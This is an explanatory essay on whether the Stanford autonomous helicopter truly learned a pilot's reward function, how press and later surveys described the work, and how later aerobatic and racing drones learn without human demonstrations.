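In 2006, the helicopter flew reliable but only novice-level flips using a learned dynamics model and no inferred target. The group could not fly the tic-toc with a hand-written target, so the pilot's trajectory seems to have been essential for that maneuver. The flights are good evidence that the dynamics model and the target were both important, but almost no evidence that inferring the pilot's trade-offs was.

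The group also did not always want to reproduce the pilot's preferences. In autorotation, the pilot liked a fast approach followed by a sharp flare, but the researchers chose a slower approach. An algorithm that had recovered the pilot's reward function perfectly might have favored the fast one.

### Could the pilot's variability have supplied the weights?

Russell and Saul's description suggests a way in which the group could have inferred the weights as well. The generative model assumes that each recorded flight scatters around the intended trajectory with Gaussian noise. For a recorded entry $y$ and an intended value $z$, leaving the drift aside, the logarithm of the probability is

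$$-\tfrac12\,(y-z)^{\mathsf T}\Sigma^{-1}(y-z) + \text{constant},$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the noise. This has the same form as the tracking reward, with $\tfrac12\Sigma^{-1}$ in place of the weights. The group's algorithm already estimated $\Sigma$, so it could have used the result to penalize errors heavily where the pilot's flights agreed and lightly where they varied. The papers describe no such step.

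Such weights would resemble those from the scaling rule if the pilot's own scatter served as the typical size of each error. But scatter is an unreliable guide to what a pilot values. The pilot advised that a flip should stay in one place, yet a pilot's position often drifts during flips because holding it is difficult. The scatter alone would suggest that position matters little. A quantity may also barely vary because the physics of the maneuver constrains it, whether or not the pilot cares about it.

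To tell these cases apart, an algorithm would need information about what else the pilot could have done. An uncorrected position error is evidence of indifference if the pilot could easily have corrected it, and of a trade-off if the correction would have ruined the rotation. Inverse reinforcement learning in the narrow sense makes this comparison by computing other ways of flying and finding rewards under which the pilot's way scores better. The trajectory algorithm does not make this comparison. Its drift term can remove slow position errors, but the group added that term because it already knew the drift was unintentional.

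### Why copying the pilot's actions would have failed

The reward function was useful, even though its weights may have contributed little. Behavioral cloning shows what can go wrong without one. In *Learning to Fly* (1992), Sammut, Hurst and colleagues built an autopilot from simulator flight logs. A learning program turned the logs into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests that ends in an action, and the autopilot used the tree to fly the simulated plane along a strictly defined flight plan.

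Russell and Saul explain that behavioral cloning treats each of the pilot's actions as a correct example and each action not taken as an incorrect one. They report that the resulting policies "fail miserably" when a disturbance puts the aircraft into a state missing from the training data. A cloned policy contains no information about how the aircraft works or what the pilot is trying to do, so it provides no basis for choosing an action in a new situation.

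An invented example shows how this happens. Suppose that an aircraft is $x$ meters off course and that, because it is unstable, the error grows by 20% per step unless the controls correct it:

$$x_{t+1} = 1.2\,x_t + u_t .$$

The pilot never strays more than 1 m, and near that limit always applies a correction of $u=-0.5$. A decision tree trained on these flights would probably apply the same correction to any larger error, because the flights include no larger errors. This works at 1 m, where the next error is 0.7 m. But if a gust pushes the aircraft 3 m off course, the next error is $3.6-0.5=3.1$ m, and it keeps growing. A controller with a dynamics model and a target would calculate the correction that removes the 3 m error in one step, which is $-3.6$, or a series of smaller corrections if the controls can't move that far.

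The Stanford helicopter faced a similar situation when wind pushed it far away during a tic-toc and it had to turn inward by 90 degrees to return. The pilot had probably never demonstrated that turn at that point in the maneuver. The controller found the turn by simulating possible responses and scoring them against the target. This required a reward function, but its weights didn't have to be inferred from the pilot.

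Cloning can also work better when it includes some information about the pilot's goals. In *Goal-Directed Learning to Fly*, Isaac and Sammut (2003) separated learning which goals to set from learning the control skill to reach them. They also corrected for the pilot's reaction time and habit of anticipating the next goal. They report that the clones were robust, and they reused the learned maneuvers on a flight path that also included new maneuvers. Their result supports Russell and Saul's diagnosis, because knowing what the pilot was trying to achieve made the skills easier to reuse. It also shows that a system can learn goals without inferring a full reward function.

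### What a tracking reward cannot do

A tracking reward can guide the helicopter back to the planned path, but it is a poor measure of flying in general. A perfect loop flown 10 m to the side of the target has a squared position error of 100 m² at every step. A ragged loop that stays within 3 m of the target has a squared error of at most 9 m², so it scores much better on position, even though a spectator would probably prefer the perfect loop. Timing causes the same problem. A helicopter that flies the right path at 10 m/s but half a second late is about 5 m from its target position.

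The limitation becomes serious if something such as a tree blocks the path, because a pure tracking reward would give the highest score to flying straight through it. The researchers could add a penalty for approaching obstacles, but the controller would still steer close to the old path and rejoin it soon. A pilot knows what the loop is for, and so could abandon it, fly it somewhere else or choose another maneuver.

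A reward function over goals can guide choices in new situations. The features in Abbeel and Ng's 2004 driving example described lanes and the distance to other cars, so the same reward function could guide a car through new traffic, which a recorded path could not do because the other cars would be in different places. In another example from Abbeel's work, described in Ge's course slides, the computer learned from driving in one parking lot how to trade off a path's smoothness against qualities such as its distance from obstacles. It then used this reward function to plan a path through a new lot.

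To do the same for aerobatics, the group would have needed features that describe a good loop wherever it is flown, such as its roundness and how well it stays in one plane. Some of the advice it gave the trajectory algorithm, such as the requirement that a loop lie in a vertical plane, did express something the pilot values, but the group wrote that advice itself instead of inferring it. The inferred loops were rounder than the pilot's, but the tracking reward does not represent roundness. If a gust flattened one side of a loop, the controller would steer back to the old path instead of looking for a new one that made the rest of the loop round.

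The tracking reward suited the group's dynamics models because it kept the helicopter near the pilot's path, where the group had data. A reward over goals would have let the computer choose paths that nobody had flown, where the local models did not apply and the baseline model could be badly wrong. A path that looked excellent in simulation might have been impossible on the real helicopter.

Abbeel and colleagues proposed a library of maneuvers and a planner that could respond to a blocked path by choosing a different maneuver or moving a loop to another part of the field. But the planner would need its own objective to choose the best sequence, and demonstrations of individual maneuvers would not supply it. Reordering the maneuvers could also make the local models less accurate, because those models depend on what the helicopter has just flown.

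### Experiments that would settle the question

To measure the contribution of the weights, the group could have kept the inferred target, the local models and the controller fixed and flown the same routine with three sets of weights:

- weights from the scaling rule alone, chosen without comparing the controller with the pilot
- weights adjusted by hand to bring the controller closer to the pilot
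- weights from the 2004 algorithm, run to convergence in simulation and checked for safety before flight

If all three flew equally well in both calm air and wind, learning the pilot's trade-offs would have added nothing to that routine. Repeating the test with a hand-written target would show whether, as the group believed, the weights matter more when the target is impossible to fly. A simulator could not replace the first test because its dynamics come from the same local models that make the target nearly flyable, so almost any reasonable weights would do well in it.

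Measuring how much the target contributed would require comparing hand-written, single-demonstration and inferred trajectories, as described earlier, with the weights also held fixed. Even then, it might not be possible to assign the target a percentage of the success. If the tic-toc fails without a good target and also fails without a good dynamics model, then adding whichever one is missing makes the whole difference between failure and success.

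Neither experiment would test whether the system had learned what the pilot values. To test that, the group could have asked the pilot to rank new flights, including good loops in the wrong place and poor loops close to the target, and compared the ranking with the reward function's scores. A tracking reward would probably do badly on this test, even if it let a helicopter fly an excellent airshow.

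## Why did the helicopter become the standard example of apprenticeship learning?

Stanford's September 2008 press announcement about the airshows, *Stanford's 'autonomous' helicopters teach themselves to fly*, describes helicopters that learn stunts by watching other helicopters, and algorithms that work out the trajectory the pilot was aiming for. It presents apprenticeship learning as an alternative to having engineers write the instructions from scratch, and does not mention reward functions.

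Reporters mostly repeated the headline. New Atlas, a technology site, also described a helicopter that learns by watching others in the air. AVweb's *Autonomous Helicopters Teach Themselves Aerobatics* contrasted learning from an expert with following pre-programmed instructions. Live Science wrote that the robot learns by observation "rather than using software to control flight", but this is wrong because software set all four controls 20 times a second. Strickland (2008) gave a better account in Discover's *Helicopters Learn to Fly Themselves by Studying an Expert Pilot*, explaining that the pilot flew each maneuver several times and an algorithm then determined the "ideal trajectory" behind the attempts.

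No helicopter watched another one. The computer on the ground learned from logs of the pilot Garett Oku's flights.

### The award and the commentary

Specialists noticed the work before the press did. In July 2008 the group's paper on combining several demonstrations won the award for best application paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning in Helsinki. Stanford also lists a student fellowship award for the autorotation paper.

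Coates told Communications of the ACM that people liked the winning paper partly because the group had used an off-the-shelf learning algorithm to solve "a strange little application nobody had thought of before". The algorithm was expectation–maximization, a standard statistical method, which fitted the hidden trajectory in alternating steps. Coates added that people knew how hard the problem was. The group had been arguing for some time that AI could solve problems that classical methods could not, and now it had an example.

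The system still relied heavily on classical methods to fly the helicopter. The Kalman filter and the linear quadratic regulator (LQR) both date from around 1960. The group's advance was to give them a better target trajectory and better models of the helicopter's dynamics.

Ng told the same magazine that engineers had usually designed such controllers by choosing the parameters themselves, for example how hard to pull back on the stick when the helicopter pitches too far forward. He called this slow and said it often performed much worse than machine learning. In the Stanford system, LQR computed these responses, but people still chose the reward weights that determined them.

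In July 2009, Communications of the ACM published the group's own article as a research highlight, with an introductory commentary by Russell and Saul. They begin with a scene from *The Matrix* in which two people trapped on a roof load a helicopter "pilot program" into their brains, then suggest watching the Stanford videos before reading the paper. They write that the system learned aerobatics "of superhuman quality" from a few minutes of expert flying, though the group had used about 20 minutes for the baseline model alone.

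The commentary also presented the helicopter to a general computing audience as an example of inverse reinforcement learning. Russell and Saul explain that the idea entered AI in the late 1990s but is older in economics, citing a 1978 study of how firms' demand for labor changes over time. They describe the helicopter's reward function as learned from the pilot's behavior. Russell was an expert on the subject but also close to the work, since he was a founder of this line of research and had been a co-author of Ng's.

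They were more cautious about other difficult robotic tasks, writing that comparable success was "not yet a routine application of off-the-shelf methods", although apprenticeship learning offered a plausible template. This qualifies Coates's explanation. Expectation–maximization was a standard method, but the group had to design the model it fitted, including the drift terms, the corrections to the dynamics and the pilot's advice.

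### Was the pilot just programming an autopilot?

The sharpest criticism in the press came from The Register, a British technology site, in its September 2008 article *Boffins produce aerobatic copycat-copter pilotware*. It proposed a more accurate headline: "human pilot programs computer autopilot using sensor-equipped helicopter". It argued that earlier programmers had failed because they knew only in general terms what a maneuver consisted of. Oku knew how to fly one but could not have expressed this in numbers, so the sensors supplied them. Once the computer had accurate descriptions of the desired and actual motion, it could "easily enough line up the two".

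Oku, the pilot, decided which maneuvers to fly and in what order, and the computer could not have devised an airshow routine itself. The researchers picked the usable demonstrations, wrote the form of the dynamics equations and set the reward weights. Roboticists often call this kind of work "programming by demonstration", and if programming a machine means specifying what it should do, Oku did a large part of the programming.

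But The Register also wrote that the computer could repeat a move after "seeing" it succeed once. The group had flown flips and rolls from a single demonstration in 2007, but it used several flights to build the tic-toc and the airshows, and the flight the computer then tried to reproduce matched none of them. The inferred loops were rounder than any Oku had recorded, so the computer was correcting his demonstrations as well as learning from them.

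Matching the helicopter's actual motion to the desired motion was also difficult. The controller needed accurate predictions of how the helicopter would respond, and the baseline model was often badly wrong in aerobatics. By adding data from autonomous flights to the local models, the group nearly halved the position error in the first airshow without any further contribution from Oku. This was learning in the ordinary technical sense, because the system performed the task better after receiving more data, even though people designed the procedure and decided when to repeat it.

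The objection therefore works against "teach themselves by watching" but not against "learning".

The Register also doubted that the method would be useful. It argued that engineers normally develop flight programs from simulations and wind tunnels, and that a human pilot adds nothing to the performance of a Space Shuttle or a B-2 bomber. This assumes that the engineers have a good model, which the Stanford group did not have for aerobatics. The site had a better argument when it asked how stunts would help a helicopter find land mines or track wildfires, two uses that the university had suggested, since those jobs require steady flight. Ng's answer in the announcement was that people would need very reliable controllers before they trusted helicopters with such missions. Aerobatics can show that a controller copes with difficult dynamics, but a few successful airshows are little evidence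 of how often it would fail over a wildfire.

### What later authors say the helicopter learned

Press coverage in 2008 exaggerated the helicopter's independence but correctly reported that the algorithm inferred a trajectory. Some later technical accounts describe that inference less accurately.

The clearest case is Arora and Doshi's *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which calls the helicopter an early and well-known application that "brought significant attention" to the field. It says that inverse reinforcement learning extracted the pilot's preferences over 24 features from recorded flights, and that the resulting reward function was used to teach a real helicopter advanced maneuvers. It cites the 2006 paper, but in that paper Abbeel and colleagues report choosing the reward function's weights by hand.

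The 2006 paper's wording makes this mistake easy to make. Just after describing the hand-chosen weights, Abbeel and colleagues write that "the algorithm still converged in a small number of iterations". In their conclusion, they say they used apprenticeship learning algorithms to determine the reward function, without mentioning the manual step. Someone who read only the conclusion would get roughly the survey's version.

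The mistake might also affect how the survey's readers judge the field. Arora and Doshi warn that existing methods do not scale well beyond a few dozen states or about ten actions, which limits most demonstrations to toy problems. A helicopter has twelve continuous state variables and four continuous controls. If inverse reinforcement learning had produced its reward function, the flights would be an exception to this limit. Because people chose the weights, the flights are weak evidence that the methods can handle problems of that size.

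The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, a 2018 introduction to inverse reinforcement learning, describes a loop of testing a policy and refitting the dynamics model, which the group used on the helicopter. The article attributes this loop to Abbeel and Ng's 2004 paper on reward functions, but the loop comes from their 2005 paper. The two papers are easy to confuse because they share authors and both have "apprenticeship learning" in their titles.

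Teaching material can create the same impression without being false. Ge's slides on Abbeel and Ng's 2004 algorithm list the autonomous helicopter, four-legged walking and simulated highway driving among the problems that apprenticeship learning algorithms had solved. This is true of apprenticeship learning in the broad sense, but a student who sees the list in a lecture on the 2004 paper could reasonably conclude that the paper's algorithm flew the helicopter.

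Abbeel's own courses give a different explanation. In *Advanced Applications*, a lecture for Berkeley's introductory AI course, Klein, Abbeel and Dragan begin the helicopter section with a video of the tic-toc and ask how a computer could perform it. They go through the sensors, state and controls, then ask what the reward should be. They can write one down for hovering, but for a flip they ask instead, "what's the target trajectory?" They suggest writing the trajectory by hand, show a video of the result titled "Flips (?)", and move on to demonstrations, time alignment and the finished airshow. The lecture has no step in which an algorithm infers reward weights.

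Abbeel's graduate lecture *Autonomous Helicopter Flight* (2019) likewise divides the learning into a target trajectory and a dynamics model. Abbeel compares the project with the earlier MIT helicopter, for which experts engineered the controllers after studying a pilot's demonstrations. His slides describe the key to the Stanford work as "automatic engineering of controllers" from demonstrations. This is fair for the trajectory and the model, which MIT's engineers had to work out for each maneuver, but it overstates the automation elsewhere, since the Stanford researchers still chose the reward weights and redesigned the controller for the chaos maneuver.

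*Perfecting Aircraft Maneuvers with Reinforcement Learning*, an aerobatics paper from April 2026, also emphasizes trajectories. It calls the Stanford work the most prominent research in its area and adopts a similar approach for its own aircraft. It says the Stanford group first generated trajectories of the intended maneuver and then designed a controller using apprenticeship learning. That order is correct, but the paper uses "apprenticeship learning" only for the second step, when most of the learning from the pilot happened in the first. It also calls the helicopter "self-made", but the group had bought a hobby model and added instruments.

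The 2004 algorithm also interests people who write about AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* compares it with a proposal for training AI systems to imitate a person. In the essay's description of the algorithm, Hugh is the expert, Eva finds a reward function that distinguishes Hugh from every policy so far, and Arthur looks for a new policy that Eva would mistake for Hugh. The essay notes that, by Abbeel and Ng's own account, Eva's reward function need not be the real one. So even if the algorithm had chosen the helicopter's weights, they would not necessarily have shown what the pilot valued.

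In these examples, the accounts that Abbeel helped to write for students credit the trajectory and the model, while the survey, written by people outside the project, credits the reward function:

| Text | What it says the system learned | Paper it cites or discusses |
|---|---|---|
| Russell and Saul | A dynamics model, and a reward function that specifies both the trajectory and the penalties | 2009 article |
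| Arora and Doshi | The pilot's preferences over 24 features | 2006 paper |
| The Gradient | A dynamics model, improved by testing policies | 2004 paper, for the 2005 method |
| Ge's slides on Abbeel and Ng | Not specified; credits apprenticeship learning in general | 2004 paper |
| Klein and colleagues | A target trajectory | 2010 article |
| Abbeel, 2019 lecture | A target trajectory and a dynamics model | 2010 article |

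### Why the example lasted

Anyone can see, without any mathematics, that a helicopter hanging by its tail and rocking back and forth is doing something difficult. Stanford University put videos of the main flights online with their dates, including the second airshow from two camera angles. Even The Register, in a skeptical article, included a video of the tic-toc and called the work "a pretty cool trick". The 2004 driving experiments tested inverse reinforcement learning much more directly, but part of their evidence was a table of closely matching numbers, which is harder to present in a lecture.

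The helicopter also had few competitors. If most demonstrations of inverse reinforcement learning were toy problems, as Arora and Doshi say, survey authors who wanted a spectacular example on a physical machine had a reason to include the helicopter even though its connection to the method was loose.

The claim that the computer outflew its teacher made the story even better. A machine that only copies an expert inherits the expert's mistakes, so a student who does better seems to have understood what the expert was trying to do. The university's announcement, Strickland, and Russell and Saul all repeat the claim, which is best supported for precision and consistency in rehearsed routines. The helicopter work also addressed the recognized problem of learning from imperfect experts. The Gradient notes that Ng and Russell had already identified this as an important subject for research, and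 in 2018 it still described learning a reward function from such experts as the next problem to solve. The helicopter had coped with an imperfect expert a decade earlier, but by inferring a trajectory.

Aerobatics also illustrates the usual argument for learning from demonstrations, which is that people can do many things well without being able to specify them. The Stanford engineers had tried to write the trajectory for a tic-toc and failed. Driving is a weaker example because a skeptic can reply that an engineer could list the rules and adjust the weights. The helicopter example also works for both readings of "reward function", because a teacher can ask "what is the reward?" and answer with a trajectory, as in the Berkeley lecture.

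The people who built the helicopter went on to teach the subject. Abbeel became a professor at Berkeley, where the introductory course puts its materials online for other teachers. Jamshidi adapted most of the slides for *Advanced Applications*, a lecture at the University of South Carolina, from the Berkeley materials, including the helicopter section. Abbeel's reputation and the helicopter's have also supported each other. The computing society ACM awarded Abbeel its 2021 Prize in Computing and credited him with pioneering apprenticeship learning in robots (ACM, 2022). That gives one person a lot of credit, since Atkeson and Schaal had taught a robot arm from demonstrations in 1997. A biography from CIFAR, a Canadian research institute, lists helicopter aerobatics first among the skills Abbeel's robots have learned.

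The term "apprenticeship learning" also helped. Abbeel, Ng and Coates used it in the titles of papers about inferring reward weights (2004), learning a dynamics model (2005) and flying the complete helicopter system (2009 and 2010), so anyone who looked up either the term or the helicopter would find the other. But using one name for different methods also made it easy to overlook their differences and credit the 2004 algorithm with flights that relied more on the later work.

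## Do aerobatic drones still learn from pilots?

Most of the leading aerobatic and racing drones since 2020 were developed without recordings of a human pilot. Their designers either computed a target trajectory or wrote a reward function and had a computer find a path in simulation. But the first systems after the Stanford helicopter still began with demonstrations.

The Stanford trajectory algorithm turned several recorded loops into one target loop. *Parameterized maneuver learning for autonomous helicopter flight* (2010) used several demonstrations to learn an adjustable version of a maneuver, which could generate a large class of trajectories. An autonomous helicopter flew several maneuvers learned this way. If the size of a loop were adjustable, for example, a planner could fit the loop to the available space without another demonstration from the pilot.

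Abbeel also applied the approach to surgical robots. In *Superhuman performance of surgical tasks by robots* (2010), people guided the robots' arms through a figure eight and a two-handed knot, and the researchers extracted a smooth reference trajectory from the recordings. The robots then repeated it at gradually increasing speeds, correcting each run's commands based on the previous run's errors. They ended up 7 to 10 times faster than the best guided motion. "Superhuman" is generous, since a person steering robot arms is probably much slower than a surgeon tying a knot by hand. Abbeel acknowledges in the 2011 slides that the robots were "blind" and that each skill depended on its starting conditions.

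### A computer in place of the pilot

A quadrotor is a small aircraft with four propellers that steers by changing the speeds of its motors. In *Deep Drone Acrobatics* (2020), Kaufmann, Loquercio and colleagues taught one to fly loops, barrel rolls and the Matty flip, in which it turns to face backward and flies a loop in reverse. Unlike the Stanford helicopter, it had all its sensors and its computer on board.

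Kaufmann and colleagues calculated the target trajectories. Each is built around a circle of radius $r$, flown at a constant speed $v$. If $v$ equals $\sqrt{rg}$, gravity alone bends the path at the top of the loop, the quadrotor needs no thrust there, and the formula for its orientation breaks down. They therefore required

$$v > 1.1\sqrt{rg}.$$

For a radius of 1.5 m the limit is 4.2 m/s, and they chose 4.5 m/s.

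The path and heading determine the thrust and tilt the quadrotor needs. The thrust must provide any acceleration the path requires beyond gravity. Because the propellers push along only one axis of the body, the direction of the thrust also determines the tilt. The thrust is 2.4 times the quadrotor's weight at the bottom of this loop, and 0.4 times its weight at the top, where it points downward.

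This calculation ignores drag and the time the motors take to change speed, but a quadrotor can follow the result quite closely. The Stanford engineers never managed to write a target for the tic-toc. They could have used similar arithmetic, but their model was much less accurate in aerobatics.

The quadrotor learned from demonstrations flown by a computer rather than a pilot. In a simulator, a receding-horizon controller with access to the quadrotor's exact state followed the target. A neural network learned to issue the same commands using only inertial readings, points tracked in the camera image and the target.

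This is a form of behavioral cloning, which usually fails when the aircraft reaches a state missing from the training data. To prevent this, Kaufmann and colleagues let the partly trained network fly in the simulator, calculated what the expert controller would have done in each state it reached, and added those commands to the data. They trained on 150 simulated flights in five rounds. A human pilot could hardly replace the expert controller, because the method requires exact control settings for thousands of states that result from the network's mistakes.

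In simulation, the network's average position error in the loop was 24 cm, compared with 43 cm for a conventional system that used the same sensors with state estimation and receding-horizon control. In an unbroken sequence of six maneuvers, the network succeeded in 95% of runs and the conventional system in 70%. A version of the network given the target but no sensor data completed only 20% of the loops, so playing back a plan without feedback worked poorly for quadrotors, as it had for helicopters. The real quadrotor completed all ten attempts at each of the three maneuvers, though thirty successes are still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 10%.

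### Racing without a target trajectory

In drone racing, the designers don't need to specify a path at all. Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, trained a racing quadrotor called Swift with a reward that consists mainly of progress toward the next gate,

$$\lambda\,(d_{t-1}-d_t),$$

where $d_t$ is the distance to the gate's center at step $t$ and $\lambda$ is a weight. Smaller terms reward smooth commands and keeping the gate in the camera's view, and a crash costs points and ends the run. Between two gates, the progress terms add up to the distance by which the drone has closed in, so a detour earns nothing extra. Each training run has a maximum length, so a faster drone passes more gates and collects more reward.

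The network found its own route by trial and error in 100 million simulated steps, which took 50 minutes on one workstation. Swift issues 100 commands a second, so these steps correspond to more than 11 days of flight, during which the Stanford helicopter would have burned about 2,000 tanks of fuel.

Errors in the simulator would have made the real drone fly badly, so the researchers recorded about 50 seconds of real flight on the track. A network trained in simulation flew the drone while external cameras measured its true motion. The researchers compared the measured accelerations with the simulator's predictions. The simulator then corrected each new prediction using the errors from the five recorded moments with the most similar state and thrust. The network trained for another 20 million steps with these corrections.

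The Stanford idea that has survived most clearly is correcting a general model with data from flights along the same route. Swift does this too, but the corrections in Stanford's local models depended on elapsed time. Swift has no timetable, so its corrections depend on what the drone is doing. Its data came from flights under its own controller, whereas the Stanford group's first data came from the pilot.

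Swift raced three human champions, who had practiced on the track for a week, and won 15 of 25 races. Its best time was half a second faster than the best human time. Eight of its ten losses came from collisions, four with the opponent and four with a gate.

The track included a split-S, the maneuver that had taken six months to program and test at MIT. Swift flew it more tightly than Alex Vanover, a former world champion, although nobody had demonstrated it or written it down. In a sense, a person had still required it, because the professional pilot who designed the track placed two gates so that a drone had to fly a descending half-loop to pass through both.

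Kaufmann and colleagues also compared Swift with methods that plan a path and then follow it. These methods did as well or better in an idealized simulation, but their performance collapsed when the dynamics were realistic or the state estimates were noisy. Methods that computed the path in advance were especially sensitive. After a disturbance, the old path may no longer be the fastest way to the next gate.

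Most later racing drones have taken the same approach. According to *MonoRace* (2026), networks trained by reinforcement learning are increasingly replacing systems that track a trajectory. The MonoRace drone, from Delft University of Technology, won an autonomous race in Abu Dhabi in April 2025 and also beat three former human world champions, as DeGeurin (2026) reported in *An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record*. According to 张 (2026), in *荷兰一款AI控制无人机时速达百公里*, its network sets the motors directly, 500 times a second, the drone reached 100 km/h using a single camera, and the organizers supplied both the drone and the track. The system therefore had to work with an unfamiliar aircraft and course. The contest with the pilots was a three-round knockout, so the result rests on few races.

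Some racing drones still follow planned paths. *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (2025) reports that a team whose drone planned its trajectories also reached the podium in several categories in Abu Dhabi, with a top speed of 43 km/h in the main autonomous event.

### Aerobatics from waypoints

A race course can be defined by the gates a drone must fly through, but a maneuver such as a barrel roll also requires specifying how the drone tilts. Researchers at Zhejiang University therefore describe a maneuver by a few waypoints, each with a position and a tilt. A person chooses the waypoints. In the group's first system, a computer then calculated a smooth trajectory through them for the drone to follow.

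Xinhua's *Autonomous drones surpass human pilots in precision, revolutionizing aerial agility* (2025) reports that this drone flew three consecutive maneuvers over a 220 m course, using maps loaded in advance. It stayed within 15 cm of its path at up to 7 m/s. It always got through a series of six narrow gates, while human pilots succeeded 12.5% of the time. Xinhua calls these opponents China's top drone pilots, but UAS Vision's *Chinese Algorithm Beats Veteran Human Controller in FPV Drone Race* describes a single professional with five years of experience. Since 12.5% is one in eight, the comparison may include as few as eight human attempts.

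Han, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reactive Aerobatic Flight via Reinforcement Learning*, then dropped the trajectory and kept the waypoints. Their network takes the next two waypoints as input and is rewarded for passing each at nearly the right place and tilt. An untrained network would almost never earn this reward, so training starts close to a waypoint and moves the starting points farther back as the network improves. Because the network reacts to the waypoints' current positions, the real drone could repeatedly fly upside down through a moving gate that a drone following a precomputed path would have missed.

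Recent work has also revisited the in-place flip, which gave the Stanford group so much trouble. In *AcroRL*, Rodriguez, Sayag and colleagues (2026) used a quadrotor with reversible thrust, which can hover upside down as a model helicopter does with negative collective. Their reference trajectory is constant and requires the quadrotor to stay in place, which no aircraft of this kind can do while turning over, just as no helicopter could fly the ideal flip of 2006. Instead of asking a pilot for a better target, they used reinforcement learning to train a network that adjusts the reference during the turn. The real quadrotor's RMS position error stayed below 0.33 m.

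### What replaced the pilot's flights

| System | Target | Dynamics model | Controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford airshows | Inferred from the pilot's flights | Fitted to the pilot's flights, then to autonomous ones | LQR, recomputed during flight |
| Kaufmann and colleagues, 2020 | Calculated from circles and smooth connecting curves | Standard quadrotor simulator | Network that imitates a computer expert |
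| Swift | None; reward for progress through gates | Simulator fitted to flight data, then corrected with 50 seconds of autonomous flight | Network trained by reinforcement learning |
| Han and colleagues | Waypoints chosen by a person | Idealized equations, varied at random | Network trained by reinforcement learning |

The pilot's flights gave the Stanford group a path that a helicopter could fly and data on how the helicopter responds. With quadrotors, both are easier to get from other sources. Their propeller blades have a fixed pitch, and a common model treats each propeller's lift as proportional to the square of its speed. Kaufmann and colleagues still needed real flight data for Swift because they found aerodynamic forces hard to derive from first principles. But the remaining errors were small enough to handle by measuring them, as Kaufmann's group did, or by randomly varying the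 simulated physics during training, as Han and colleagues did, so that the network learns to cope with a range of possible drones.

Quadrotors also tolerate errors in the model better. The one in *Deep Drone Acrobatics* could produce four times its own weight in thrust, compared with two or three times for some model helicopters, so it had more power to correct an error. Its network also issued commands five times as often as the Stanford controller, which gave errors less time to grow.

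This success does not show that a helicopter could learn aerobatics without a pilot. Recent work on aerobatics with conventional helicopters seems scarce. One of the closest comparisons is the drone in *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Reinforcement Learning for Maneuver Control of a Variable-Pitch MAV* (2025), which changes its blade pitch as a helicopter does with its collective control. It learned flips in simulation and flew them in reality, but a sliding part tended to stick when the commands were small, leaving a persistent error. A simulator doesn't reproduce such a fault unless someone models it.

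In surgery, by contrast, the robots in *Surgical Robot Transformer* learned to tie knots, handle needles and manipulate tissue by imitation. Thread and soft tissue are probably much harder to simulate than a propeller.

The newer drones also lack the quick refitting between flights that the Stanford group relied on. *Learning Agile Quadrotor Flight in the Real World* (2026) notes that quadrotor networks typically stay fixed after training, so they adapt less well when conditions change.

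### Where people still matter

Imitation is still useful alongside reinforcement learning, since networks that start by imitating an expert often need less training afterward. But people are hardest to replace when the goal is style, because no instrument can measure whether a loop looks good the way a stopwatch can time a race. Han and colleagues, for example, added a reward term that keeps the drone's nose pointing along its path, partly because human pilots fly that way.

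In *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025) tested how well such hand-written terms capture what people like. Their reward function for repeated loops favored speed around a circle and penalized jerky commands and departures from a vertical plane, much like the advice the Stanford group gave its trajectory algorithm. They showed pairs of simulated flights to the person who had written the reward function and asked which was better. Excluding ties, the person's choices matched the function's scores on 561 of 924 pairs, or 60.7%, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

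Some of the disagreement may come from people judging inconsistently, because two similar clips are hard to rank. Merk and colleagues mainly blame the formula, which scores each instant separately, while people judge the timing and smoothness of the whole movement. They also acknowledge that observers cannot directly see energy use or rotation rates, and that their judgments depend on the viewing angle.

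Their alternative is to learn the reward function from the comparisons. Five neural networks each score a flight. If $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the average scores of two flights, and $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ measure how much the networks disagree about each, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first flight is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_1-\mu_2}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose the average scores are 12 and 10. If both disagreements are 1, the prediction is 92%, but if both are 3, it is only 68%. Training adjusts the networks until the predictions fit the person's choices, and reinforcement learning then looks for flights that score well.

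When the hand-written reward was used to generate artificial preferences, the method reached 88% of the score achieved by training directly on that reward, compared with 55% for an older preference method. These figures come from three training runs per method, with a large spread, and they measure how well the method recovers a known reward, not how good the loops look. The more relevant test used 1,000 human judgments. A real 220-gram quadrotor flew the resulting loops, then a vertical figure eight that the researchers had trained from human preferences alone.

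This is much closer to learning what a person values than anything the Stanford group did, and the person doesn't need to know how to fly. But it requires many answers from that person. Labeling and training for the loop took nearly five hours, whereas Oku, the Stanford pilot, flew each routine about ten times. A comparison shows only which of two flights is better, while a demonstration contains the speed, tilt and timing of a whole maneuver. If an expert can already fly a maneuver beautifully, recording it is probably still the quicker way to teach its style.
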